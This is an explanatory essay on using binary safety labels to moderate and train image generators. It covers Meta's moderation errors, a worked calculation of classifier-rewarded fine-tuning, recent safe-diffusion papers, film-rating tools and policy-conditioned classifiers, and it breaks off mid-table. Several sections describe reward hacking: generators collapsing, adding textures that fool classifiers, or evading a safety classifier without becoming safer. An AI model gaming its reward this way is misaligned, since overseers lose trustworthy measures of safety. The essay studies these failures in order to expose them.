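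The missing context was text printed on the picture, so Facebook could fix this error with better software. It improved its detection of such text in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in one 30-day period in 2023, the change sent an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. The page does not report how many of these the reviewers allowed, so the change kept up at most 2,500 additional posts in that period.

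Nick Ut's 1972 "napalm girl" photograph shows a naked girl, Phan Thi Kim Phuc, fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. In 2016 a Facebook moderator removed it from an account in Norway, so better software would not have helped. The newspaper Aftenposten and then the prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the picture in protest, and Facebook removed both posts. The company first defended the removals, then reversed them the next day. DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016) quotes Facebook's explanation that the picture was "an iconic image of historical importance".

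The moderators knew what this photograph showed. *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform’s Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016) reports that, according to two former employees, trainers had used it as an example of what to remove. It showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent, so a perfect detector of naked children would also have removed it.

In an interview with NPR (2016) that July, Facebook's policy chief, Monika Bickert, argued that people had to remain in charge of moderation because software couldn't understand context. But Facebook trained its front-line moderators to use as little discretion as possible, partly because they handled more than a million complaints a day. Senior executives could weigh the photograph's history against the rule, but they could review only a handful of pictures this way.

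### Facts that are not in the picture

Some facts that determine whether a picture is harmful cannot be seen in it. Consent is the clearest example. An intimate photograph that a woman posts of herself can be identical to one that a former partner posts to humiliate her.

Suppose a website receives 1,000 intimate photographs that look the same in every relevant way, and 300 of them were uploaded without the subject's consent. A classifier that sees only the pictures has to treat them all alike. If it marks them safe, it makes 300 false negatives, and if it marks them unsafe, it makes 700 false positives. Even perfect image analysis can't reduce the errors below 300, so the website needs other information, such as a complaint from the person in the photograph.

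Meta treated AI-made nude images of two public figures, one American and one Indian, differently. It added the American image to a bank of known violations, which lets its systems find and remove copies automatically. It did not add the Indian image until the Oversight Board asked about it. Meta had relied on news coverage as a sign that consent was missing, and the Indian case had received none. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) proposes treating the use of AI in an intimate image as itself a sign of missing consent. That seems a sensible default, though it will sometimes be wrong about people who generate pictures of themselves.

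A photograph shows only how old someone looks, and a 19-year-old can look 16. It doesn't show who the audience is, and evidence of its purpose may be elsewhere on the page. In one case the Oversight Board reviewed, Facebook had left up a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. Coded Polish text on the picture encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, and the user's profile said they were transphobic. A classifier with better language skills could have caught the text, but the profile wasn't part of the picture.

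Banks of known images can spread one person's mistake widely. A human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's banks, and the system then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Even a correct entry could lead to wrongful removals if people later posted the same picture to criticise it.

The Board accepts that automation works for a large part of moderation, and that speed is essential for child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, so it does not want Meta to give up automation. Leaving every doubtful picture online until a person can review it can hurt the people shown. But removing doubtful pictures automatically can also do harm. Early in the Israel–Gaza war, Meta lowered its thresholds for removing violent content, and its systems took down a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital.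 They also rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review.

Meta has since announced a move to more advanced AI models for moderation. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write that these models could reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers some of the worst material, but that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In a decision about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled, the Oversight Board (2026) asked the company to prioritise human review in "edge cases".

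Images that can't be judged without context are hard to find, because a classifier's score is a poor guide to them. Meta's response to the breast-cancer decision included more human review where the company was less confident in its automation. This should catch blurry or unusual pictures. But a stolen intimate photograph can be just as sharp and ordinary as one its subject chose to post, so both would get the same confident score and neither would go to a reviewer.

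## What happens when a safety label is used as the reward

When developers use a safety classifier's output as the reward for training a generator, the classifier's mistakes change what the generator produces. A short calculation shows how this happens in a simple case.

### The calculation

Training on a reward alone would let a generator abandon everything it had learned. If grey squares scored well, it could answer every prompt with a grey square. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

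average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over pictures the new model generates, of the logarithm of each picture's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes change. A large β keeps the generator close to the original, while a small β lets it move further away to increase the reward.

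For a given prompt, call the old probability of a picture p₀, its new probability p and its reward r. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one picture to another gains nothing, so the following quantity must be the same for every picture:

r − β × (log(p / p₀) + 1)

Rearranging gives the new probabilities:

p = p₀ × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the proof. The formula is much older than image generators. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

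Now suppose the reward is 0 for flagged pictures and 1 for the rest. This multiplies the frequency of flagged pictures relative to unflagged ones by exp(−1/β), but doesn't change the relative frequency of two pictures with the same label. A close-up of a killing and a wrongly flagged photograph of surgery therefore become rarer by the same factor.

With β = 0.2, the factor is exp(−5), or about 1/148. In this invented example, the classifier catches most harmful pictures but also flags some harmless ones.

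| Kind of picture | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 12% | 0.10% |
| Harmless, flagged | 8% | 0.07% |
| Harmful, missed | 3% | 3.7% |
| Harmless, not flagged | 77% | 96.1% |
| **All harmful pictures** | **15%** | **3.8%** |

Training reduces harm by about three quarters, but the share of harm that comes from pictures the classifier misses rises from a fifth to 97%. These pictures become slightly more common, because they replace some of the flagged ones. Training also almost eliminates the harmless pictures that the classifier wrongly flags.

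Optimizing the reward more strongly, by lowering β, reduces harm only up to a point. The share of harmful pictures is 8.5% with β = 1, 5.6% with β = 0.5 and 3.8% with β = 0.2. It levels off at 3.75% as β approaches zero, because 3 of every 80 unflagged pictures are harmful and the reward can't distinguish them from the other 77. Only a classifier that misses fewer harmful pictures can lower that limit.

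The floor exists because this classifier misses the same pictures every time. Its error rates would be the same if its mistakes were random, with any harmful picture having a 20% chance of passing each time it was scored and any harmless one having about a 9% chance of being flagged. But a harmful picture would then earn an average reward of 0.2 and a harmless one about 0.91. With β = 0.2, harm would fall to 0.5%, and no type of harmless picture would disappear. Consistent errors in a reward are therefore much worse than random errors at the same rate.

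The formula also applies to each prompt separately. If the original generator produces flagged pictures for the prompt "naked" 99% of the time, training with β = 0.2 still leaves 40% of the pictures for that prompt flagged. If every picture is flagged, they all get the same reward, and the ideal solution is to change nothing. Real training doesn't treat prompts separately, since what a generator learns from one prompt affects its output for others.

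### What a continuous score changes

A continuous reward gives different values to pictures on the same side of the threshold. A vague prompt might produce a bowl of fruit, swimmers in bikinis or a marble nude, with harm scores of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.45. A hard reward with a threshold of 0.5 gives all three a 1, so their proportions don't change. If the reward is 1 minus the harm score, their rewards are 0.98, 0.70 and 0.55. With β = 0.2, the frequency of the swimmers relative to the fruit falls to 25% of its former value, and that of the nude falls to 12%.

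Using a continuous score as the reward, instead of a binary label, pushes the generator's pictures away from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a picture that scores 0.49 is hardly safer than one that scores 0.51, but a binary reward doesn't train the generator to avoid the first. Continuous scores can also still differ when every picture in a batch falls on the same side of the threshold, so training can learn from a batch in which every binary reward would be the same.

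A continuous reward makes the generator produce fewer harmless pictures that look a bit like harmful ones. These pictures would have passed the threshold, but pictures with lower harm scores now earn more reward. A threatening flyer with a harm score of 0.15, for example, becomes about twice as common relative to the swimmers. If the score mostly measures the classifier's confidence, a continuous reward leads the generator to make pictures that the classifier labels safe with more confidence, whether or not they are safer.

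### Swimsuits without people

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained Stable Diffusion on feedback from a classifier for sexual and other unsuitable content. Their method calculates how small changes to the generator would alter the reward and adjusts the generator accordingly, instead of generating many pictures and reinforcing the best. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits; afterwards, it produced empty swimsuits laid flat.

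The researchers presented this as a success because the prompt is ambiguous and a garment on its own is safer to show at work. For a clothing shop it might be a loss, since most pictures of people in swimsuits are harmless. They reported no counts and didn't say how many of the original pictures the classifier would have flagged, so the example can't show whether the people disappeared because of false positives or merely doubtful scores.

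Another experiment explicitly aimed to remove people from pictures. The prompt was "a farmer market", and the reward fell whenever an object detector found a person. The original generator usually put people in the background, but after training the pictures contained only vegetables. The swimsuit experiment had a similar result, although its reward was meant to measure safety.

They also trained the generator to make images of bears, dogs and mice that an ordinary image classifier would mistake for cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures, which was enough to earn the reward because the classifier relied on texture. A safety classifier could have a similar weakness, and a generator trained on its label might learn to change how a scene looks without changing what happens in it.

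### Over-optimisation in image models

Clark and colleagues saw a more obvious failure when they rewarded an image generator for pictures that a program scored highly for aesthetic quality. They used 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The pictures improved at first but became nearly identical with further training.

Several remedies helped only partly. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the scoring program's internal signals did not prevent the collapse. An extra reward for variety made the pictures more varied but less attractive. To measure over-optimisation, the researchers trained on one model of human preferences and checked the results with another. On this test, scaling down the changes that training had made worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

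More recent work has found the same kind of failure with other rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the prompt. Under all of them, generators learned to produce unrealistic visual artefacts that scored highly. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early halts training before the collapse but does not remove the cause.

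Binary rewards can also reduce variety, though none of this is about safety. In the ideal solution, a binary reward preserves the variety among unflagged pictures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real training with a small β tends to miss that solution and converge on a few acceptable outputs.

Suppose 1% of a generator's varied pictures are flagged, and it could eliminate those by producing a narrower range. That would raise the average reward by 0.01, so narrowing is worthwhile if it increases the divergence by less than 0.01/β. With β = 0.2 the limit is 0.05, which corresponds to giving up about 5% of the range. With β = 0.001 the limit is 10, and the generator could produce only a type of picture that used to make up one in 22,000 of its outputs and still score higher overall. A varied generator with no flagged pictures would score higher still, but it may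 be much harder to learn.

The paper makes a qualitative prediction about language models, which write one word or part of a word at a time. The collapse that Clark and colleagues observed suggests that image generators can fail in a similar way. With a safety reward, the harm would depend largely on what the generator collapsed to. A single dull landscape would be useless but harmless. Under a hard reward, however, a harmful picture that the classifier misses gets the same reward as the landscape.

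### Rewarding a generator for avoiding nudity

*ForceForget*, by Han and Li, is the most direct recent test of a safety reward. The reward is a picture's "neutral" score minus twice its "porn" score, so a picture with scores of 0.9 and 0.05 gets 0.8, while one with 0.3 and 0.6 gets −0.9. The reward is continuous, with no threshold. Training used only four one-word prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic".

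The researchers then generated pictures from 931 sexual prompts and used NudeNet to look for five exposed body parts. Their "removal rate" is the share of pictures in which NudeNet found none. The name is slightly misleading because generators don't start at zero. A closely related version of Stable Diffusion scored 78.3% without any safety training.

When the generator was trained with the safety reward alone, its safety rate, as measured by the detector, rose from 90.8% after ten rounds to 96.1% after fifty. Over the same period, a score for how well its pictures matched ordinary captions fell slightly, from 31.05 to 29.84. The score for round forty was 21.16, which is either a misprint or a brief collapse.

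To counter this, Han and Li added an alignment reward. A captioning program describes each picture, and a filter deletes sexual words from the description, so that "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". The reward is higher if the picture fits the cleaned caption, and higher still if it fits the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth". With both rewards, the removal rate reached 98.0% and the caption score was 30.79.

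That is better on both counts, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the combined run lasted sixty rounds and the researchers tested its caption score on 3,000 captions instead of 1,000. The results also depend heavily on how the rewards are weighted. When the safety reward counted double, the removal rate was only 82.0%, which is strange if the safety reward is what removes nudity. There is only one figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real effect or an unlucky run.

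The alignment reward alone, without a safety classifier, raised the removal rate to 93.9%. It worked because it rewarded the generator for producing a clothed person. A penalty for nudity doesn't specify what to produce instead, so a generator can avoid it by producing a flat swimsuit or nothing recognisable.

Han and Li acknowledge that their fixed weights treat mild and severe prompts alike, so training may erase too much from mild ones and penalise severe ones too little. Their classifier's two scores don't show how harmful a discreet nude might be compared with an explicit sex scene.

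### Steering towards a safe description

The reward in Kumar and colleagues' *SafeDiffusion-R1* contains a binary label, even though it uses no safety classifier for pictures. The reward's model turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers, which are similar when the contents are similar. The "safe direction" is the average list for some descriptions labelled safe minus the average list for some labelled unsafe.

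The reward then depends on the prompt:

1. If the prompt leans towards the unsafe side, the program shifts its list of numbers half a step in the safe direction and rewards pictures that match the shifted version.
2. Otherwise, it rewards pictures that match the prompt as written.

The reward is continuous, but the choice between these two rules is a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, with a threshold at zero. Two nearly identical prompts on either side of zero are therefore rewarded under different rules. A medical student's request for a picture of a breast examination could easily be classified as unsafe, and the generator would then get a higher reward for showing something else.

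The paper compares several reward designs by NudeNet's average unsafe score on nudity prompts. It also reports FID, a standard measure of how much a set of pictures differs from real photographs (lower is better).

| Reward | Average unsafe score | Match with prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Match safe prompts, avoid matching unsafe ones | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
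| The same, plus a fixed penalty from a yes/no judge | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Only avoid matching unsafe prompts | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steering reward | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The third row comes closest to a test of adding a binary label. A vision-language model judges whether the picture matches an unsafe description, and if it does, the reward drops by a fixed amount, such as 5 points. This lowered the unsafe score and slightly reduced quality, so a binary penalty can help, but the steering reward did far better without one.

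The fourth row looks like over-optimisation. A generator can avoid matching the word "nude" by producing pictures of nothing in particular, and the last two columns suggest that this one partly did so. Describing safety in more detail didn't reliably prevent such damage either. One variant that used a wide range of safety descriptions scored 10.8% on GenEval, the test of objects, counts and colours, compared with 42.1% for the original generator.

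Safety training evidently doesn't have to make a generator worse at other tasks. The main version's GenEval score rose to 47.8%. Much of that gain probably came from the more than 7,000 GenEval-style prompts in its training data, but a version trained only on nudity prompts still reached 44.1%.

### Correcting a picture while it forms

The steering program that Han and Lee train intervenes every few steps while a picture takes shape. Each time, its reward is

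weight × (harm score before − harm score after) − cost of intervening − distance from the uncorrected picture

The weight grows towards the end, when it is clearer what the picture will show. The last two terms discourage unnecessary corrections, much as a KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes to a model. When the picture is finished, the program gets a further reward for the picture's beauty and match with the prompt, minus the picture's remaining harm score.

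Every term in this reward is continuous. The harm score gives 40% of the weight to NudeNet's score and 60% to the score from OpenAI's moderation service, so it covers violence and self-harm as well as nudity. The final reward mostly protects image quality. Without it, the share of pictures counted as inappropriate rose only from 19% to 22% on ordinary test prompts, while FID worsened from 15.8 to 18.4.

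### When the evaluator resembles the reward

If researchers train a generator on a classifier and then test it with the same classifier, the improvement will look larger than it is. In the invented example at the start, the classifier flagged 20% of pictures before training and 0.17% afterwards. Researchers could truthfully report that flagged content fell by 99%, although actual harm fell by only 74%. The 3.7% of pictures that are harmful but missed by the classifier wouldn't appear in the report.

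Each of the three recent systems has some version of this problem.

| System | Is the reward binary? | What judges safety |
|---|---|---|
| *ForceForget* (Han and Li) | No | NudeNet and Q16 |
| *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar and colleagues) | No, but a yes/no decision about the prompt selects the rule | NudeNet and Q16 |
| *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee) | No | The same blended score with a threshold of 0.5, and Q16 |

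Circularity is the greatest concern for Han and Lee, because they trained the model to lower the same blended harm score that they use in their main measure, the share of pictures scoring above 0.5. On ordinary prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, that share fell from 41% to 21%. They recognised the circularity and repeated the test with Q16, which had played no part in training. The share fell from 43% to 20%, so the improvement isn't limited to the two detectors used in training.

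*ForceForget* uses different programs for reward and evaluation, but its reward classifier and NudeNet both check the picture itself for sexual content. *SafeDiffusion-R1* has a less obvious overlap. Its reward comes from a CLIP-family model, which compares pictures with texts, and Han and Lee describe Q16 as CLIP-based too, so the reward model and Q16 may well share some weaknesses.

Which generator appears safest can depend on the classifier. Kumar and colleagues trained one variant by penalising unsafe content without giving it safe descriptions to steer towards. NudeNet found 15 exposed body parts in this variant's pictures, compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the original generator. But Q16 marked 33.4% of the variant's pictures as inappropriate, compared with 18.1% for the main version. The paper's abstract reports the 15 detections and the 18.1% together, although they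 come from different generators.

Agreement between classifiers is also weak evidence about harms that most of them detect poorly. Han and Li trained a version of the generator against nudity and violence, with nothing in the reward about hate. A variant of Q16 then marked 9.5% of its pictures for hate-related prompts as inappropriate, down from 32.5%. Perhaps the training generalised, or perhaps the generator now makes blander pictures that Q16 passes even when they are hateful. The ordinary Q16 often missed hateful pictures in UnsafeBench. People could settle the question by judging a few hundred pictures from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

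These papers do show that training can make nudity much rarer, as measured by several detectors. People would probably largely agree with that part of the result, because exposed body parts are visible and the detectors are reasonably good at finding them.

### Context, culture and drift

The calculation predicts that after training, most of the remaining harm will be of kinds the classifier can't detect. None of the three systems' papers tests this. A test would require people to label random samples from before and after training, looking at both the prompt and the picture. They would need to check for threatening words, coded symbols and stereotypes, all of which can get past a detector of nudity or gore.

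The swimsuits are almost the only evidence for the opposite prediction, that harmless pictures near the threshold will disappear. The usual quality checks aren't designed to detect such losses. Han and Li tested ordinary captions and portraits of 110 celebrities, and found that a face-recognition program could still identify 90.7% of the portraits. A generator could pass both tests and still be unable to illustrate a breast examination. Prompts from medical textbooks and museum catalogues would be a better test.

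Women may also become rarer in generated pictures. Suppose half the harmless pictures for some prompt show women and half show men, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the pictures of women and 12% of the pictures of men. That gap is about as wide as the largest Leu and colleagues measured. With a hard reward and β = 0.2, the women's share falls from 50% to 44%. OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 2 makes this plausible. The company deleted every flagged picture from the training data, which resembles training with a very small β, and this reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions more than that of "man".

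Cultural differences are harder to accommodate in a reward than in a filter. A service can set different filter thresholds in Sweden and Singapore, but if training has removed a type of picture from the generator, users in both countries lose it. The loss need not be permanent. Clark and colleagues stored what training had changed as a small add-on to the generator, which they could weaken or blend with one trained on a different reward. They tried blending only with rewards for human preference, and it produced smooth mixtures of style. A company could in principle keep an add-on for each country, but it is unknown whether blending would work for two cultures' ideas of harm, and someone would first have to collect the labels.

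Lamba and colleagues list "continual alignment under changing norms" among the field's open problems. Retraining from the original generator may be easy, since *ForceForget* took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and stores its changes as an add-on that developers can discard. Retraining the altered generator would be harder. In the invented example, wrongly flagged pictures end up as about one in 1,500 of the pictures it produces, so a method that learns only from the generator's own pictures would rarely have one to reward.

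An outdated label may be harder to notice when it is used as a reward. The BBFC learns that opinion has changed when viewers complain about a rating or a distributor resubmits an old film. Users of a generator see only the pictures it still makes, so they may not realise that it has stopped making a harmless kind.

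## Labels that carry more than one bit, and when one bit is enough

A binary label carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. One way to keep more information is to record what a picture or film contains and decide later whether it is harmful. People with different standards can then use the same record and return to it when their standards change.

### One viewing, several countries' ratings

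The BBFC has tried to turn this idea into a service. In May 2025 it announced a pilot of CLEARD, a tool that produces age ratings for several countries from one viewing (BBFC, 2025). A trained person watches the film and records its content, and software converts the record into local ratings. Such software can learn how the issues that British officers record relate to issues in other countries, and build a list of rules for producing local ratings, as the BBFC describes in its account of an earlier project with Amazon. Otherwise someone in every country would have to watch everything in full, which the University of Bath, on its page about the project, calls unworkable for financial and logistical reasons.

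In principle, this solves the problem of the two boards with opposite priorities, because the record lists violence and sex separately. But a rule can only use what the viewer wrote down. If a country restricted films that mock a religion and the viewer's form had no line for that, the software couldn't identify those films, however well it had learned the country's other rules. Rules learned from old ratings would also reproduce old standards until somebody updated them.

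The public evidence that CLEARD works comes from the organisations that built it. Dreamix's *BBFC International Classification Project*, a contractor's case study, describes ratings for over 100 countries that are as accurate as those of the local authorities. Neither the BBFC nor Dreamix seems to have published an error rate. The pilot was due to run until the end of 2025, and no results appear to be public. The BBFC featured CLEARD in its 2025 annual report announcement but didn't mention it in the 2026 one. In June 2025 the BBFC (2025) reported that the FSK, the German film board, was seeking official accreditation for CLEARD, but there is no sign yet that the authorities have granted it. The BBFC could be selling the tool without publicity, so the lack of news doesn't show that it failed. The FSK has had its own questionnaire-based tool since 2021. According to FSK's *All information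 and services at a glance*, this is now its most used procedure, though a state representative has to approve the results.

The BBFC did report on a different tool, which it used on the HBO Max catalogue before the streaming service launched in Britain in March 2026. The software flagged issues such as violence, nudity or bad language, and officers reviewed the flags and set every rating. The BBFC says this took six months, and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken around 1,570 officer working days. These figures don't show how much work the tool saved, because about a dozen full-time officers could also put in 1,570 days of work in six months. The BBFC doesn't say how many days its officers spent with the tool's help, so the saving is probably large, but its size is unknown.

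Advanced Television's *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (2026) reports that the technology was tested against the BBFC's key content issues. Again, no accuracy figures seem to be public. The most useful figure would be the number of important scenes the tool missed, because an officer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but someone would have to watch the rest of the film to notice a missed scene.

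A third tool, Mira, scans video and records the strength, severity and timing of each issue without applying any country's rules. The government gave the BBFC £988,856 to turn it from a prototype into a finished product between October 2025 and September 2026. That deadline has passed, and the BBFC does not appear to have announced the outcome.

### What Australia's checks found

Australia has published the kind of figures that are missing in Britain. In 2016 it began a trial of a Netflix tool that turns data about a film's content into an Australian rating and a line of content advice. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes how government assessors watched a random sample of 127 titles and made recommendations to the national Classification Board. The tool's rating matched the Board's for 117 titles (92%). It was one step higher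 than the Board's for five titles and one step lower for the other five.

Officials set the threshold for "broadly consistent" openly and in advance. A rating one step too high still qualified if the title was a borderline case, but a rating that was too low never did, because it would not protect viewers adequately. The Board could also rely on the assessors' reports instead of watching each film itself, so the 92% isn't quite a comparison of two independent judgements.

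The Board changed the tool's content advice more often than its ratings. Over the whole trial, officials examined 252 titles, many chosen because they looked likely to expose problems. The Board changed 147 of the tool's decisions, and in 104 of those it changed only the content advice. For one film, the tool had listed strong themes, violence, blood and gore, and coarse language. The Board removed "blood and gore" because it mentions this only when it is the main kind of violence, although the officials thought viewers would have found the extra detail useful.

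Australian Classification's *Classification Board and Classification Review Board Annual Reports 2024-25* describes more mixed results from later checks. Most corrections to the Netflix and Spherex tools again changed only the advice, but most corrections to the Amazon and IARC tools changed the rating. The IARC tool, which covers mobile and online games, is probably the largest working example of separating description from judgement. Developers fill in a questionnaire about a game, and the software works out a rating for each participating country.

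| Tool | Ratings in the year | Checked closely | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Only advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |

These figures are not error rates, because officials looked closely at film ratings that seemed wrong or had drawn complaints, and at higher-risk games such as shooters and simulated gambling. When they corrected a game's rating, they raised it six times as often as they lowered it. This is partly because they picked risky games, but it would also fit with developers understating the harmful content in their own games. If developers do that, even perfect national rules would produce ratings that are too low.

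### Classifiers that read the rules

A policy-conditioned classifier reads a written policy along with the picture. It estimates P(unsafe | picture, policy), while an ordinary classifier estimates P(unsafe | picture). A customer can therefore get a different verdict by editing the policy, without changing the model. The approach began with text. *Llama Guard* (2023) gave a language model a list of risks, with guidelines on what counts as unsafe for each, and aimed to make the model adapt to different guidelines.

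*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) classifies images against a written policy. The default policy has nine categories, most with a list of things an image should not contain and a list of things it can. A customer can permit medical nudity by moving it from the first list to the second. The classifier returns a verdict, a category and a short explanation. The category is useful even when the verdict is "safe". On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, the classifier put about 36,000 images in the category for weapons and drugs but marked only about 11,000 of those unsafe.

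To teach the model to follow a changed policy, the researchers took pictures that broke a rule, permitted the whole category and changed the correct answer to "safe". In other examples, they permitted up to three unrelated categories and left the answer as "unsafe". Without these, the model could have learned that permitting any category makes a picture safe.

They measured flexibility by combining the share of exemptions that a classifier handles correctly (E) with its accuracy on safe and unsafe pictures (A):

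score = 2 × E × A / (E + A)

The larger version of LlavaGuard scored 89.9, which, combined with its accuracy of 90.8%, implies that it handled about 89% of exemptions correctly. ImageGuard, a classifier with a fixed policy, handled about 17% correctly. The measure is seriously flawed because the right answer to every exemption is "safe", so a classifier that calls everything safe gets them all right and scores 66.7. One of Meta's classifiers scored 66.9 while catching fewer than 1% of the unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard caught 91% of them, so its score doesn't come from calling everything safe. But the test only switched whole categories on and off, so it doesn't show whether the model would allow medical nudity as an exception while still blocking pornography.

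Finer changes are harder. Song and colleagues trained their classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs in which the picture stays the same and one policy blocks it while another permits it. Each pair adds a penalty of

max(0, m − (unsafe score under the blocking policy − unsafe score under the permitting policy))

Suppose the required gap m is 1. If the classifier gives the picture 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.6 under the permitting one, the penalty is 0.6, and it disappears once the two scores are at least 1 apart. A classifier that reacts only to the picture gives the same score under both policies, so it always receives the full penalty. Removing the penalty lowered the larger version's average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2.

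Even so, the classifier coped much better with the kinds of policies it had trained on.

| | Correct, policies like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training | Correct, other policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard (larger version) | 86.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% |

People and the two general models did slightly better on the unfamiliar policies, so those weren't harder in themselves. PolicyShiftGuard seems to have partly learned a particular family of rules. Even on the unfamiliar policies, it was better than Gemini at changing its verdict when the policy for a picture changed, with a policy shift score of 70.4 to Gemini's 55.9.

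Tests on text give more reasons for caution. *LPG* (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard, a model built to apply customers' own rules, did so only 36% of the time. It had evidently learned what unsafe text usually looks like and kept flagging it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded policies without changing their meaning and found that this still altered verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the models under one policy and the least steady under another, so a company would have to test the exact wording it planned to use.

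Reasoning before answering can improve accuracy, but it is slow. In Song and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen3.5 went from 60.2% to 67.2% correct when it reasoned first, and its time per case rose from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. When they trained PolicyShiftGuard to reason first, it did worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, also relies on reasoning to apply a policy that the developer supplies, but it reads only text, so its results would be weak evidence about pictures. Song and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

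Newer systems give customers even more to adjust. *SingGuard* (2026) comes with more than 80 specific types of risk, and a customer can narrow, widen or replace the policy each time the model runs. This is convenient, but testing covers only some of the policies customers might write.

### Keeping the disagreement

A written policy defines in advance what counts as harmful. Where people disagree about that, a dataset can keep all their ratings instead of a single label. The simplest way is to store "13 unsafe, 12 safe" instead of "unsafe", which requires no extra ratings once 25 people have judged the picture. But collecting that many ratings is expensive. At DIVE's rate of about 32 ratings per picture, a training set of 100,000 pictures would need 3.2 million ratings.

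Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes fuller use of such data. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men, and the software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their judgements and combines them. The researchers tested it on abusive comments, not pictures. Juries chosen by content moderators changed 14% of the verdicts.

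The choice of jury can change the label. Suppose 80% of a religious minority find a picture harmful, but only 30% of everyone else does, and the minority makes up a tenth of the population. A representative jury of ten would cast 3.5 votes for "unsafe" on average, so the picture would usually pass. A jury with five members of the minority would cast 5.5, and the picture would usually fail. Both results would correctly reflect the jurors' opinions. An ordinary majority label also depends on who the raters were, but usually nobody chose them for their views or recorded how they were chosen.

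Being able to choose the jury is also a weakness, because a company could try several and keep the one whose verdicts it liked. Publishing the jury's make-up would at least let outsiders object. The method also needs good predictions for each rater. A language model had weak results when it imitated DIVE's groups, which suggests that real ratings are hard to replace.

### Rewards with several parts

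A binary reward suppresses a wrongly flagged photograph of surgery as strongly as a close-up of a killing. Training the generator on severity would fix this fault. Suppose people rate the killing 1 for severity and the surgery 0.1, and the reward is 1 minus the rating. With β = 0.2, relative to a picture rated 0, the killing becomes about 148 times rarer, while the surgery falls only to exp(−0.1/0.2), or 61%, of its former frequency.

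Nobody seems to have tested this on an image generator. Researchers have tested rewards with several parts, such as Han and Li's mixture of safety and alignment and Han and Lee's blend of two harm detectors. But the harm scores in these systems came from classifiers, and none of the systems learned from human severity ratings. Such ratings exist in datasets like that of Helff and colleagues, who had annotators sort pictures into four levels, from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe", but who thought two levels were usually enough for documenting safety.

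Adding separate scores into one reward can also go wrong. Suppose the reward is beauty minus harm. A striking picture of cruelty with 0.9 for beauty and 0.5 for harm gets 0.4, while a dull landscape with 0.3 for beauty and 0 for harm gets 0.3, so training would favour the cruel picture. A larger weight on harm would reverse the order of these two, but a more beautiful cruel picture might still score higher than the landscape. A veto would avoid this problem. It would add a binary label to the reward for whether a picture breaks an absolute rule, and any picture that did would get zero, however beautiful it was.

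A generator rewarded by a policy-conditioned classifier has to receive the policy too. Suppose half the training examples use a policy that permits a medical nude and half use one that forbids it. The picture then gets a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and a generator that isn't given the policy can only learn from the average of 0.5.

### A nude in a medical leaflet

Take a photograph from a cancer charity's leaflet in which a woman examines her breast. A nudity detector gives it 0.93, and with any ordinary threshold the label is "unsafe". A fuller record might contain this:

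- visible nipple: yes
- sexual act or pose: no
- apparent age: adult
- setting: medical, with printed instructions
- subject's consent: unknown

Different users can then apply their own rules to the same record.

| User | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health charity | Nudity is allowed in medical material | Publish |
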